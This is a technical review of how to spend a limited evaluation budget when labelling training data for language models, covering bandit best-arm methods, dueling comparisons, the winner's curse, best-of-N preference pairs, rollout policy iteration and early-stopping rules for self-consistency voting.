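Karnin, Koren and Somekh (2013), in *Almost Optimal Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits*, introduced sequential halving, which divides the budget equally among rounds and drops half of the remaining candidates after each. Eight candidates require three rounds, so 240 evaluations give 80 per round:

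1. Evaluate all 8 candidates 10 times each and keep the best 4.
2. Evaluate these 4 candidates 20 times each and keep the best 2.
3. Evaluate these 2 candidates 40 times each and keep the best one.

An even split would give each of the eight candidates 30 evaluations. Karnin and colleagues proved that the number of evaluations their method needs is within a doubly logarithmic factor of the theoretical minimum. This factor, the logarithm of a logarithm, grows very slowly.

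Khair and Komiyama (2026) point out in *Rethinking Successive Rejects Algorithms* that the original sequential halving ranks candidates only by the current round's evaluations. Each finalist has had 70 evaluations by the end, but the decision uses only 40 of them. Ignoring the earlier ones wastes data, though it simplifies the mathematics by keeping the rounds statistically separate. In the example, an approximate calculation with ties broken at random puts the chance of choosing the wrong candidate at 22% for an even split, 18% for the original sequential halving, and about 12.5% for a version that ranks on all evaluations so far. More than half of the improvement over an even split comes from using the earlier evaluations.

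Halving helps a little even when $H$ predicts no advantage. With seven inferior candidates that all succeed 50% of the time, the even split picks the wrong candidate about 58% of the time and the original sequential halving about 54%. Some of the inferior candidates do badly in the first round by chance, and halving then moves the budget to the ones that could still be confused with the best.

All these procedures are designed to find the best candidate, which works well for choosing the preferred response in a DPO pair. They suit GRPO less well, because GRPO uses the reward of every response in the group. A candidate eliminated early has had few evaluations, and its average tends to be too low because unlucky early scores make elimination more likely.

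### New results on finite budgets

Khair and Komiyama (October 2026) kept the rules of successive rejects and changed only when candidates are eliminated. While eight candidates remain, the best one is eliminated only if it looks worse than all seven others at once, which is much less likely than looking worse than a single rival when two remain. Early eliminations can therefore rely on fewer evaluations. Under their schedule, each of the last two candidates gets about 12 times as many evaluations as the first one eliminated, compared with 4 times as many under the original schedule.

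The table compares the schedules for eight candidates. The last column gives the budget at which the final decision uses 140 evaluations of each finalist, the number needed to distinguish 60% from 50% with a one-in-twenty chance of error. This budget does not account for the risk of losing the best candidate earlier.

| Procedure | Evaluations per candidate with a budget of 240 | Budget for 140 per finalist |
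| --- | --- | --- |
| Even split | 30 each | 1,120 |
| Sequential halving, current round only | 10 (four), 30 (two), 70 (two), of which the last 40 count | 840 |
| Successive rejects | 14, 15, 18, 21, 27, 35, 53, 53 | about 630 |
| Sequential halving, all evaluations | 10 (four), 30 (two), 70 (two) | 480 |
| Successive rejects, retimed | 7, 8, 10, 12, 17, 29, 77, 77 | about 430 |

For normally distributed scores with equal noise, Khair and Komiyama prove that the retimed version's error falls at no less than 11/12 of the best rate that any procedure can guarantee relative to $H$. The original version's rate drops towards 1/4 of that best rate as the number of candidates grows. A procedure with four times the rate needs a quarter of the budget to reach the same very small error, but the result concerns the worst case and large budgets.

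At realistic budgets, the retimed version had the lower error on ten of twelve simulated problems with 31 to 80 candidates. The error fell from 18.1% to 9.9% on one problem but rose from 5.0% to 15.9% on another, because the new schedule dropped the first candidate after 27 evaluations instead of 53 and lost the best one too often. Khair and Komiyama explain that this kind of trade-off is unavoidable with a fixed budget, since no procedure is optimal on every problem, whereas such procedures do exist with fixed confidence. A trainer with few, very noisy evaluations per candidate should probably be careful about aggressive early cuts.

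Li, Jun and colleagues (2026), also writing in October, instead look for one candidate that very probably exceeds a target, whether or not it is the best. Their method, Halve-Then-Greedy, spends about a third of the budget evenly, then runs halving rounds, and spends the rest one evaluation at a time on whichever candidate currently looks most likely to exceed the target. With 8 candidates and 240 evaluations, it would normally give each candidate 10, use 60 in the later halving rounds, and leave 100 for the last phase. Candidates that lost in the halving rounds can be evaluated again then.

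The new goal removes the problem of near-ties at the top. If several candidates exceed the target by the same amount, finding the best is very hard, but any of them meets the new goal. Li and colleagues prove that their method benefits from this, and that in some situations an even split or sequential halving needs many more samples. Their success criterion is a Bayesian probability, so it can be inaccurate if the prior is wrong. The method doesn't produce a preference label by itself, but it would suit a trainer who only wants good responses to imitate.

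### Many prompts at once

A labelling run has to divide its budget among thousands of prompts and among the candidates for each prompt. Gabillon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues studied this as the multi-bandit problem in *Multi-Bandit Best Arm Identification* (2011). Their motivating example was a clinical trial that has to find the best treatment for each of several groups of patients.

Running a single-prompt algorithm on the pooled candidates can fail. An algorithm that favors high averages would concentrate on the easiest prompt, where responses succeed most often, and learn little about the others. Gabillon and colleagues therefore choose by gap. Their rule, GapE, computes an index for each candidate of each prompt,

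$$-\hat\Delta + \sqrt{a/N}$$

and evaluates the one with the highest index next. Here $\hat\Delta$ is the estimated distance from the best other candidate for the same prompt, $N$ is the number of evaluations so far, and $a$ controls how much the rule explores. The index is high for candidates that are close to the decision or that have had few evaluations.

With $M$ prompts and $K$ candidates each, the probability of an error on at least one prompt is at most $2MKT\exp(-(T-MK)/(144H))$, where $H$ now sums over all candidates of all prompts. If the trainer splits the budget evenly among prompts and samples adaptively within each, $H$ is replaced by $M$ times the difficulty of the hardest prompt, which is never smaller than the sum and can be far larger. This comparison assumes the goal is to get every prompt right. Gabillon and colleagues designed GapE to reduce the error on the worst prompt,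 but a trainer who wants many correct labels has a different goal.

The difference is large when one prompt is a near-tie. Take ten prompts with two candidates each. On nine of them the success rates are 60% and 40%, and on the tenth they are 51% and 49%. With 2,000 evaluations, an even split gives each candidate 100. GapE aims to allocate evaluations roughly in proportion to $1/\Delta^2$, which gives the near-tie 92% of the budget.

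| Allocation | Evaluations per candidate: clear prompts, near-tie | Wrong on a clear prompt | Wrong on the near-tie | Average wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Even | 100, 100 | 0.2% | 39% | 4% |
| Proportional to $1/\Delta^2$ | 9, 917 | 19% | 20% | 19% |

The second allocation halves the error on the worst prompt but makes the other nine labels much less reliable. This is a bad tradeoff for a trainer, because choosing the worse response on the near-tie lowers the success rate by only two percentage points, compared with twenty on a clear prompt. If the gap were 0.2 percentage points instead of two, the near-tie would take more than 99.9% of the budget and its label would still be close to chance.

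Stephenson, Newcombe and colleagues (2026), in *Best Agent Identification for General Game Playing*, encountered this problem when looking for the best program for each of many video and board games. In many games, several programs always won or always lost, and GapE kept sampling these tied programs to find a single best one. Their method instead runs the evaluation that could most reduce simple regret, the average difference in quality between the best candidate and the chosen one. On two large collections of games, it substantially reduced both simple regret and the share of wrong choices compared with earlier methods.

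If the chosen responses are what matter, simple regret is the more sensible target for labelling. If the trainer wants correct preference labels, capping the evaluations and discarding undecided prompts also works here. Successive rejects and sequential halving already have this cap, because they fix each prompt's budget in advance. Stephenson and colleagues count this as a weakness, since evaluations can't be moved to the prompts where they would help most, but it also limits how many are spent on prompts that stay undecided.

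### When evaluations are comparisons

So far each evaluation has scored one candidate. When a judge instead compares two candidates at a time, statisticians call the problem dueling bandits. Eight candidates form 28 pairs, so spreading 240 verdicts evenly gives each pair eight or nine. With 64 candidates there are 2,016 pairs, so the same 240 verdicts would leave most pairs unjudged.

It's also less obvious what "best" means. *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits* (Saad, Thuot and Verzelen, 2026) uses the most common definition, the Condorcet winner, which is the candidate that beats each of the others more than half the time. A Condorcet winner may not exist. Suppose verdicts come equally often from three judges, who rank three responses as A, B, C; as B, C, A; and as C, A, B. Each judge is consistent, but A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each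 two times out of three. More verdicts only make this cycle clearer. Average win rates don't identify a best response either, since all three responses win half of their comparisons.

When a Condorcet winner exists, one way to identify it is to show that it beats every rival. The number of comparisons this takes is proportional to the sum of $1/m^2$ over the rivals, where $m$ is the winner's probability of beating that rival minus $1/2$. This sum has the same form as $H$, with margins in place of gaps, and a single near-tie dominates it.

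Saad and colleagues exploit a second route, which is to show that every other candidate loses to somebody. Suppose A beats B 51% of the time and C 70% of the time, and C beats B 80% of the time. The direct route costs about $1/0.01^2 + 1/0.2^2 = 10{,}025$ units, nearly all of it on A against B. The indirect route rules out B through its loss to C and rules out C through its loss to A, for $1/0.3^2 + 1/0.2^2 = 36$ units. (A unit here is the same constant times $\log(1/\delta)$ in both cases.)

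The indirect route also takes extra comparisons to find an opponent that beats B convincingly, because nobody knows beforehand which one does. If only one of many opponents does, the search has to try most of them. Saad and colleagues prove that the best trade-off between this search and the later certification determines the total number of comparisons needed, up to logarithmic factors, and that no procedure can avoid it. Their algorithm scores each remaining candidate partly by how it does against a strong opponent, drops the lowest-scoring eighth, and repeats.

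The saving relies heavily on the assumption that a winner exists. If B beat A 51% of the time, the three responses would form a cycle. The same evidence would still rule out B and C, and the procedure would name A as the winner although there is none. For judge models this assumption needs checking, which requires the many samples comparing A and B that the procedure was meant to avoid. If A and B are both good responses, it may be more sensible to treat them as tied.

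### Why a few large rounds suit the hardware

GapE and the last phase of Halve-Then-Greedy use the results of all earlier evaluations to choose the next one. In principle this makes the best use of every result, but running evaluations one at a time is inefficient on a graphics processor. The processor has to load the model's weights to generate each token. It can use the same load for many responses at once, so up to some limit, a batch of 80 rollouts takes little longer than a single one.

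For one prompt with 8 candidates and 240 evaluations, an even split takes one round, sequential halving takes three, successive rejects takes seven, and one-at-a-time sampling takes 240. With 64 candidates, sequential halving needs only six rounds, while successive rejects needs 63. Each extra round adds to the wait because a round lasts as long as its longest rollout, which for a reasoning model can be many times the typical length.

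Working on many prompts in parallel removes part of this disadvantage. A trainer with 1,000 prompts can run one evaluation for each at the same time and keep the processors busy, even if each prompt's evaluations must run one after another. This works well for building a dataset in advance, but less well within a training step, where the model update has to wait for the slowest prompt and the batch shrinks as the other prompts finish. Sequential halving with all evaluations pooled keeps much of the statistical benefit, and the trainer knows the size of each round in advance.

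## Breadth against depth: calculations and early simulations

Best-arm procedures start from a given set of candidates, but the trainer also has to decide how many candidates to sample.

### The winner's curse

Suppose 16 responses all have a true success rate of 50%, and a trainer runs four rollouts from each. There is a 64% chance that at least one response succeeds in all four rollouts. The highest observed success rate among the 16 averages 91%, although no response is better than any other.

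The response with the highest noisy score is usually overrated, because a high score tends to reflect luck as well as quality. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder often overestimated the item's value the most.

A simple model shows the size of the effect. Let the candidates' quality follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let each evaluation add independent normal noise with standard deviation $s$. The average of $m$ evaluations then has a variance of $1 + s^2/m$, of which only the 1 comes from quality. A candidate with an average score of $x$ therefore has an expected quality of

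$$\frac{x}{1 + s^2/m}$$

With $s = 2$ and a single evaluation, that is one fifth of the score.

Now let $e_n$ be the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.03 for 4 draws, 1.42 for 8, 1.77 for 16, 2.07 for 32 and 2.34 for 64. The highest of $n$ average scores has an expected value of $e_n\sqrt{1+s^2/m}$, and applying the correction gives

$$\text{expected quality of the winner} = \frac{e_n}{\sqrt{1+s^2/m}}$$

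Sampling more candidates raises the numerator, and evaluating each candidate more times lowers the denominator. The table shows the result for 64 evaluations and $s = 2$.

| Candidates × evaluations each | Winner's average score | Winner's true quality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 64 × 1 | 5.24 | 1.05 |
| 32 × 2 | 3.58 | 1.19 |
| 16 × 4 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 8 × 8 | 1.74 | 1.16 |
| 4 × 16 | 1.15 | 0.92 |

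The widest search produces by far the highest score, but the response it selects is worse than the one selected from 16 candidates, so a trainer who compared the splits by their top scores would choose the wrong split.

If all candidates have the same number of evaluations, correcting the scores doesn't change their order. The correction matters when some candidates have more evaluations than others, or when the trainer uses the score itself, for example to keep only responses above some threshold. The trainer can also get an unbiased estimate of the winner's score by evaluating it again and using only the new evaluations.

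The lowest-scoring candidate is underrated in the same way. If the trainer pairs the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of 16 candidates after four evaluations each, the gap between their scores averages 5.0, while the true gap averages 2.5. By symmetry, the split that gives the best winner also gives the pair with the largest true gap.

### How the best split changes with the noise

With a budget of $T$ evaluations, $m$ equals $T/n$, so the winner's quality depends on the noise and the budget only through $s^2/T$. The next table keeps $T$ at 64 and varies the noise.

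| Candidates × evaluations each | Noise 0.5 | Noise 1 | Noise 2 | Noise 4 | Noise 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 64 × 1 | **2.10** | 1.66 | 1.05 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| 32 × 2 | 1.95 | **1.69** | 1.19 | 0.69 | 0.36 |
| 16 × 4 | 1.71 | 1.58 | **1.25** | 0.79 | 0.43 |
| 8 × 8 | 1.40 | 1.34 | 1.16 | **0.82** | **0.47** |
| 4 × 16 | 1.02 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.46 |

The trainer should sample fewer candidates when evaluations are noisier. Halving the noise has the same effect as quadrupling the budget. So with noise of 2 and 256 evaluations, the best split in the table is again 32 candidates, now with 8 evaluations each. In this case, quadrupling the budget doubles both the number of candidates and the number of evaluations per candidate.

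For rollouts scored 0 or 1, the noise is twice as large as the differences between candidates when success rates average 50% and have a standard deviation of 22 percentage points. If the standard deviation is only 10 points, the noise is about 4.9 times as large, and 8 × 8 is the best split.

The exact choice matters little near the optimum. When the noise is 2, both 32 × 2 and 8 × 8 come within 7% of the best result, so a rough estimate of the noise is enough.

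Systematic error favors breadth because scoring each response more times doesn't reduce it. Suppose the judge also has a fixed bias for or against each response, independent of quality, with a standard deviation of 1. The variance of the average score is then $2 + s^2/m$. With noise of 2, the best split moves from 16 responses scored 4 times each to 32 scored twice each, and the winner's expected quality falls from 1.25 to 1.03. The winner's expected bias is also 1.03, so the trainer selects for the judge's bias as strongly as for quality.

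The model leaves out two things that would reduce the value of breadth. First, it doesn't count the budget used to generate candidates. If generating a candidate uses as much as four evaluations, a budget of 64 evaluations covers only 8 candidates with 4 evaluations each, which is close to the best split under that assumption. Second, it assumes that quality follows a normal distribution, so a better candidate is always possible, whereas answers to a mathematics problem are either right or wrong. If 30% of sampled answers are right, 8 candidates already include a right one 94% of the time.

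### Many prompts with few responses each

With a whole dataset to build, the trainer can also use the budget for more prompts. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, from February 2026, analyzes this choice. It bounds the error in a model's estimated average score when the trainer uses $n$ prompts and $K$ rollouts per prompt. The sampling part of the bound is a constant times

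$$\frac{1}{\sqrt n} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nK}}$$

The first term comes from sampling only some of the possible prompts, and the second from sampling only some of the possible responses to them. Sampling more responses to the same prompts reduces only the second term.

If all rollouts count equally toward the budget, so that $B = nK$, the sum equals $(\sqrt K + 1)/\sqrt B$, which is smallest at $K = 1$. With 6,400 rollouts, the sum is 0.025 for 6,400 prompts with one rollout each and 0.113 for 100 prompts with 64 rollouts each.

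The answer changes if starting a new prompt is expensive. Let $c_p$ be the cost of processing a prompt and $c_d$ the cost of generating one response. The budget then allows $n = B/(c_p + Kc_d)$ prompts, and the trainer should minimize

$$\sqrt{c_p + Kc_d}\,\left(1 + \frac{1}{\sqrt K}\right)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $K^{3/2} = c_p/c_d$, so

$$K^\star = \max\left\{1,\ \left(\frac{c_p}{c_d}\right)^{2/3}\right\}$$

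A prompt that costs 8 times as much as a response justifies 4 responses, and one that costs 1,000 times as much justifies 100. When a reasoning model reads a short question and writes thousands of tokens, the ratio of prompt cost to response cost is far below 1, and the rule gives a single response. The ratio could exceed 1 for short answers about a very long document. The same calculation applies to other fixed costs, such as paying an expert to write the question.

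The bound assumes the worst about both kinds of noise. A refinement uses their actual variances and gives

$$K^\star \approx \max\left\{1,\ \sqrt{\frac{c_p}{c_d}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{rollout}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}}}\right\}$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{rollout}}$ is the average variance among responses to one prompt and $\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}$ is the variance of the average score from prompt to prompt. At a cost ratio of 8, this gives about 3 responses if the variances are equal and about 6 if responses vary four times as much as prompts.

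These rules assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that prompts are independent draws from the distribution the model will face, and that rollouts are independent given the prompt. The rules apply to measuring a model's average score, which doesn't require comparing responses to the same prompt. GRPO does require such comparisons, since a group of one response always has an advantage of zero. The analysis therefore supports preferring new prompts once groups are large enough to compare responses, but it doesn't determine how large that is. The full bound also includes a term for the reward model's errors, which adding prompts or rollouts doesn't reduce.

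Human evaluation gives similar results. For *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), Riley, Deutsch and colleagues had professional translators mark errors in the output of 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese translation systems. Three of them rated each document, producing nearly 140,000 ratings of short passages. The researchers then simulated smaller studies by drawing subsets of these ratings, and measured how often a repeated study would agree with all the significant differences found in the first.

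For a fixed number of ratings, they recommend rating twice as many documents once each instead of rating each document twice. They add that the best choice depends on whether raters or documents contribute more noise, so it may differ for other tasks. Here too, the aim was an accurate average for each system, and a single rating of a single document was often unreliable.

### When a larger N pays in preference data

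Best-of-$N$ sampling is a common way to build preference pairs. The trainer samples $N$ responses to a prompt, takes the best as the winner, and uses either a random one of the others or the worst as the loser. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) studied how the choice of $N$ affects a reward model, which learns from such pairs to score responses.

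Let $F(y)$ be the share of the original model's responses that are no better than $y$. If the loser is an independent draw from the original model, a reward model with unlimited data learns to rank all responses correctly. The difference it learns between two responses $y$ and $y'$ is approximately

$$N \log\frac{F(y)}{F(y')}$$

The scores therefore move further apart as $N$ increases. The difference between a response at the 90th percentile and one at the median grows by about 0.59 for each extra candidate. A reward model trained on limited data makes scoring errors, and larger differences make these errors less likely to reverse the order of two responses.

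However, a larger $N$ narrows the range of comparisons. A pair contains two below-median responses only if the best of the $N$ is below the median, which happens with probability $1/2^N$. That is one pair in 4 for $N = 2$ and one in 65,536 for $N = 16$. With a large $N$, the reward model therefore learns little about how to order mediocre responses. Pukdee and colleagues measure this coverage by how well the training comparisons determine the differences that matter in the test, and show that it can shrink exponentially as $N$ grows.

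They conclude that a larger $N$ is better when labels are scarce, because each pair has to be as informative as possible. When labels are plentiful, a smaller $N$ is better because the generation it saves can be used to make more pairs. In a synthetic test, $N = 2$ matched or beat larger values with 8,192 or more pairs, and with 131,072 pairs it was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than $N = 8$.

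With responses from the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset, a larger $N$ made the reward model more accurate when there were few pairs, but a smaller $N$ did equally well when there were many. A reward model trained on 2,048 pairs with $N = 16$ was as accurate as one trained on 8,192 pairs with $N = 2$. Training the first model took a quarter as many labels but twice as many responses (32,768 against 16,384).

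If choosing the best of 16 costs the same as choosing the better of two, the first dataset is cheaper whenever a label costs more than about 2.7 responses. Equal labeling costs may be realistic for images, which a person can compare at a glance, but less so for long texts. A knockout tournament takes $N - 1$ comparisons to find the best of $N$. Pukdee and colleagues give the number as at most $\log_2 N$, rounded up, but that is the number of rounds. With a judge that compares two responses at a time, the first dataset would take 30,720 verdicts and the second 8,192, so $N = 2$ would need fewer labels and fewer responses.

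The theory also assumes that the labeller always identifies the true best response. This rules out sampling error and the winner's curse, so the theory doesn't cover the choice between sampling more candidates and evaluating each one more times. It assumes that the reward model can represent the correct scores, and it measures the reward model's accuracy, not the quality of a language model trained with it.

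The difference a reward model learns between two responses grows with the share of sampled responses that fall between them in quality. In a safety dataset, oversampling low-scoring responses made the reward model more accurate, and oversampling high-scoring ones made it substantially less accurate. The safety test measured how well the model distinguished harmful responses from acceptable ones, and mediocre responses lie between the two.

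### Rollout classification policy iteration

Researchers in reinforcement learning faced the same budget problem long before language models. In their terms, a state is a situation, such as the angle and speed of a pendulum, and a policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. A state corresponds to a prompt, and the possible actions correspond to the candidate responses.

Lagoudakis and Parr (2003), in *Reinforcement Learning as Classification*, used rollouts to label the best action in a sample of states and then trained a classifier on the labels. The method became known as rollout classification policy iteration:

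1. Choose a set of states.
2. In each state, try every action several times. After the first action, follow the current policy up to a fixed horizon and add up the rewards.
3. If a statistical test shows one action to be better than all the others, label it as correct and the others as incorrect. Otherwise leave the state out.
4. Train a classifier to predict the correct action from the state. The classifier is the new policy.
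5. Repeat until the policy stops improving.

The labels are partly self-generated, because the current policy produces the continuations, while the simulator supplies the rewards.

In a companion paper, *Approximate Policy Iteration using Large-Margin Classifiers*, Lagoudakis and Parr report that about 200 states were enough to learn to balance a pendulum on a cart, starting from a random policy and in only one or two rounds. Learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a target a kilometer away took about 5,000 states when they drew them uniformly from all possible states. Drawing states that the improved policy was likely to visit reduced the required breadth to about 1,000 states. They approximated that distribution by using rollouts to choose each action along the way.

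The method gave every action in every state the same number of rollouts. *Rollout Sampling Approximate Policy Iteration* (Dimitrakakis and Lagoudakis, 2008) found that most of this effort went to states where the actions were equally good or nearly so. The method also kept sampling states that had an obvious best action.

### Choosing the next state with bandit rules

The algorithm treats each state as one arm of a bandit. Sampling a state means running one rollout for each of its actions. The algorithm keeps a pool of states and always samples the one with the highest index. In the table, $c$ is the number of times the algorithm has sampled the state, $m$ is the number of samples across all states, and $\hat\Delta$ is the estimated gap between the state's best and second-best actions.

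| Rule | Index | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count | $-c$ | Samples the least-sampled state |
| SuccE | $-c$ | As Count, but drops states that look hopeless, using successive elimination |
| SUCB1 | $\hat\Delta + \sqrt{1/(1+c)}$ | Favors large gaps and little-sampled states |
| SUCB2 | $\hat\Delta + \sqrt{\ln m/(1+c)}$ | As SUCB1, with more weight on little-sampled states |

SUCB1 and SUCB2 give priority to large gaps. GapE does the opposite because it tries to find the best response to every prompt. Dimitrakakis and Lagoudakis only wanted enough good labels to train a classifier, so it made sense to start with the labels that needed the fewest samples.

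The algorithm accepts a label and replaces the state with a new one when

$$\hat\Delta \ge \sqrt{\frac{(b_2-b_1)^2}{2c}\,\ln\frac{|A|-1}{\delta}}$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions, $\delta$ is the allowed error and $b_2 - b_1$ is the assumed range of the values. This condition comes from Hoeffding's inequality. With three actions, a range of 1 and $\delta = 0.1$, the best action needs a lead of 0.39 after 10 samples and 0.12 after 100.

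The true error can exceed $\delta$ because the algorithm checks the condition after every sample without correcting for the repeated checks. The range is also partly a guess. In the second test problem, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, values can lie between −100 and 0. Dimitrakakis and Lagoudakis set the range to 1 because the first action rarely changed the total by more than that. Using the full range would have required 10,000 times as many samples for the same lead.

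They ran each method 375 times on each problem, using 75 combinations of settings and five random seeds, and counted how many runs produced a near-optimal policy within a given number of samples. On the pendulum, SUCB1 had found 180 successful policies by 4,000 samples per run, about six times as many as the original method. The original method had no successes below 2,000 samples, by which point all four new rules had already produced a fair number. The new rules reduced the number of samples needed by up to about a factor of ten on both problems, although the methods differed less on the car.

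SUCB1 did best, but even Count, which samples states evenly and stops sampling a state once its label is clear, clearly outperformed the original method. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from stopping early rather than from choosing the next state cleverly. Extra rules for rejecting unpromising states brought no further improvement.

A short calculation shows how early stopping can save this much. Suppose the gaps are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and resolving a gap takes $1/\Delta^2$ units of sampling. An even split must give every state 400 units to resolve all gaps down to 0.05. Stopping as soon as each gap is resolved, with a cap of 400, uses an average of 39 units per state. About half of those units go to the 5% of states with gaps below 0.05, which is another reason for a lower cap.

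Dimitrakakis and Lagoudakis (2008), in *Algorithms and Bounds for Rollout Sampling Approximate Policy Iteration*, estimate Count's advantage over an even split at a factor of about $1/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the smallest gap that matters. This follows from their sum only if near-ties are very rare. If the gaps are evenly spread, the factor grows like $1/\varepsilon$, as in the calculation above.

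The experiments also suggest that this kind of training can work despite many wrong labels. The results depended little on $\delta$, and in the car problem even $\delta = 0.5$ often gave good policies. The number of labelled states mattered most, and below some threshold no method found a good policy. Dimitrakakis and Lagoudakis suggest that the choice of $\delta$ mattered little because the problems had little randomness, so labels were often right even without much evidence, and because the classifier smoothed over isolated errors. A language model is also a kind of classifier that generalizes across prompts, but its rollouts are much noisier than those in the pendulum problem.

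### Managing the actions within a state

Dimitrakakis and Lagoudakis mention in a footnote that sampling actions adaptively within a state saved little compared with sampling states adaptively. But both test problems had only three actions. Two of them have to be sampled until the end, so dropping the third early can save at most a third of the rollouts.

In *Rollout Allocation Strategies for Classification-based Policy Iteration*, Gabillon, Lazaric and Ghavamzadeh later tested the same two problems with up to 100 actions. They gave each state the same budget and used successive rejects to choose among its actions. This produced more accurate labels than splitting the budget evenly, and better policies at intermediate budgets. In the car problem, the learned policies reached the goal up to 70 steps sooner. Both methods did badly with very few rollouts and well with very many.

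The advantage grew with the number of actions, but the test favored elimination because the extra actions were copies or mixtures of the original three, which added many weak candidates to discard. Responses sampled from one language model may be closer in quality. With a few responses per prompt, the choice of prompts probably offers the larger saving, while with dozens, eliminating candidates also becomes worthwhile.

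### What a shorter horizon costs

The number of rollouts a budget allows also depends on how long each one runs. *Analysis of Classification-based Policy Iteration Algorithms* (Lazaric, Ghavamzadeh and Munos, 2016) separates the errors caused by too few states, too few rollouts per action, and too short a horizon. More sampling reduces the first two, but a short horizon causes a systematic error because every rollout misses the rewards that come after it.

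In these problems a reward $t$ steps ahead counts only $\gamma^t$ as much as an immediate one, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1. If no reward is larger than $R$ in size, cutting a rollout after $H$ steps changes its expected total by at most

$$\gamma^H\,\frac{R}{1-\gamma}$$

With $R = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the missing part can be as large as 37 after 100 steps, and 688 steps are needed to guarantee that it is below 0.1. With $\gamma = 0.95$, 104 steps are enough.

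Near-ties also require longer rollouts. Dimitrakakis and Lagoudakis show that the horizon needed to identify the best action grows without limit as a state approaches a point where the best action changes. With discounting, a trainer who ignores gaps below some size can still use one fixed horizon. Without discounting, some states may need far longer rollouts than others.

Gabillon, Lazaric and colleagues (2011), in *Classification-based Policy Iteration with a Critic*, measured the tradeoff with a fixed budget of simulated steps:

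$$\text{steps} = \text{horizon} \times \text{rollouts per action} \times \text{states} \times \text{actions}$$

In the car problem, the reward changes only when the car reaches the goal, so a rollout that stops earlier gives no information about which action was better. Longer rollouts are more likely to reach the goal, but they use more of the step budget, which leaves fewer states for the classifier. With 200 steps per round, a horizon of 12 and five states worked best. The resulting policies took about 150 steps to reach the goal, compared with about 80 for a nearly optimal one.

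The researchers then added a critic, a model that estimates the rewards still to come when a rollout stops. Without a critic, the method in effect counts those rewards as zero. Training the critic uses part of the budget, but its predictions make short rollouts informative.

The best horizon depended on the critic's accuracy. With an accurate critic, it fell to a single step, and the policies were about as good as those from a standard method that relies entirely on estimated values. With a cruder critic, the standard method's policies took 180 steps to reach the goal, and combining the critic with a horizon of 6 worked better than either the standard method or rollouts alone. In the theoretical bound, the critic's error is multiplied by $\gamma^H$, so it matters less when rollouts are longer.

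One rollout per action was the best choice in every experiment with a critic. This fits the February 2026 bound, since the bound for these methods also has one term that shrinks only with the number of states and another that shrinks with the total number of rollouts. Both bounds favor sampling new states over repeating rollouts, at least when the classifier can average out the noise in individual labels.

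Discounting can limit the damage from a short horizon, but language models rewarded only for the final answer are usually trained without it. Suppose one response leads to a correct answer 60% of the time and another 50% of the time, but a third of the first one's correct solutions exceed the token limit. If the trainer scores unfinished answers as wrong, the first response appears to succeed only 40% of the time. It then comes out ahead in 26% of comparisons with 4 rollouts per response, and in only 11% with 64. A critic could score the unfinished answers instead, but without discounting, its errors enter the label at full weight.

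## Experiments on stored answers: when to stop and what to judge again

The calculations so far used assumed noise, whereas a replay of stored answers uses the noise of a real model. In *From Discovery to Decision*, Li and Li (2026) had five small models answer 200 questions from the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU-Pro, 16 times per question in each of two runs, which gave 2,000 stored lists of 16 answers. They then applied each stopping rule to the answers in a list in order. If a rule stops after nine answers, the researchers can use the other seven to check whether the full vote would have gone the same way.

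A replay can't show whether training on the resulting labels improves a model. It also measures the number of calls, and making fewer calls doesn't always reduce waiting time.

### Stopping when the vote looks settled

Taking a vote over a fixed number of answers is known as self-consistency. *Let's Sample Step by Step* (2023) introduced Adaptive-Consistency, which checks after every answer whether the leader is already safe. Its faster version looks only at the two most common answers, with $v_1$ and $v_2$ votes. Let $p$ be the leader's long-run share of the votes that go to either of them. The rule starts by treating every value of $p$ from 0 to 1 as equally likely and updates this with the votes. As *Reliability-Aware Adaptive Self-Consistency for Efficient Sampling in LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives, the probability that the leader is really ahead is then

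$$P(p > \tfrac12) = 1 - I_{1/2}(v_1+1,\ v_2+1)$$

where $I$ is the regularized incomplete beta function. At one half this reduces to coin flips: it is the probability that $v_1+v_2+1$ fair flips give at most $v_1$ heads. A threshold of 0.95 therefore means stopping at 4 votes to 0, 6 to 1 or 8 to 2.

The 0.95 does not guarantee 95% accuracy on every question. Suppose a model gives only two answers to a question, one 55% of the time and the other 45%. The rarer answer wins all of the first four votes 4.1% of the time and reaches 6 to 1 in another 1.8% of cases, so the error is above 5% by the seventh answer and keeps growing. This happens because, as with the Bayesian stopping described earlier, the prior makes the rule overconfident about close questions.

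Early-stopping self-consistency uses a cruder rule. It splits the answers into windows, usually of a few answers, and stops when all the answers in one window agree. If the first window of four splits 3 to 1, it can stop only after a later window in which all four answers agree, whereas Adaptive-Consistency would stop after three more answers for the leader.

### What the replay saved

Li and Li compared these rules with one that stops only when the remaining votes can no longer change the winner. For example, if 12 of 16 votes are in and the leader is ahead 8 to 3, the runner-up would lose even if it got the last four votes. With $r$ votes left, the rule stops when the leader is ahead of every other answer by more than $r$, or by exactly $r$ if the leader would win the tie. The winner is then certain however the remaining answers are generated, even if they are correlated.

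| Rule, on 2,000 lists of 16 answers | Calls saved | Winners changed | Change in accuracy (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact certificate | 28.4% | 0 | 0 |
| Adaptive-Consistency, threshold 0.99 | 25.4% | 0 | 0 |
| Adaptive-Consistency, threshold 0.95 | 40.8% | 0.30% | +0.10 |
| Adaptive-Consistency, threshold 0.90 | 51.7% | 1.55% | +0.10 |
| Early stopping, windows of 4 | 37.2% | 0.45% | +0.05 |
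| Early stopping, windows of 8 | 15.3% | 0 | 0 |
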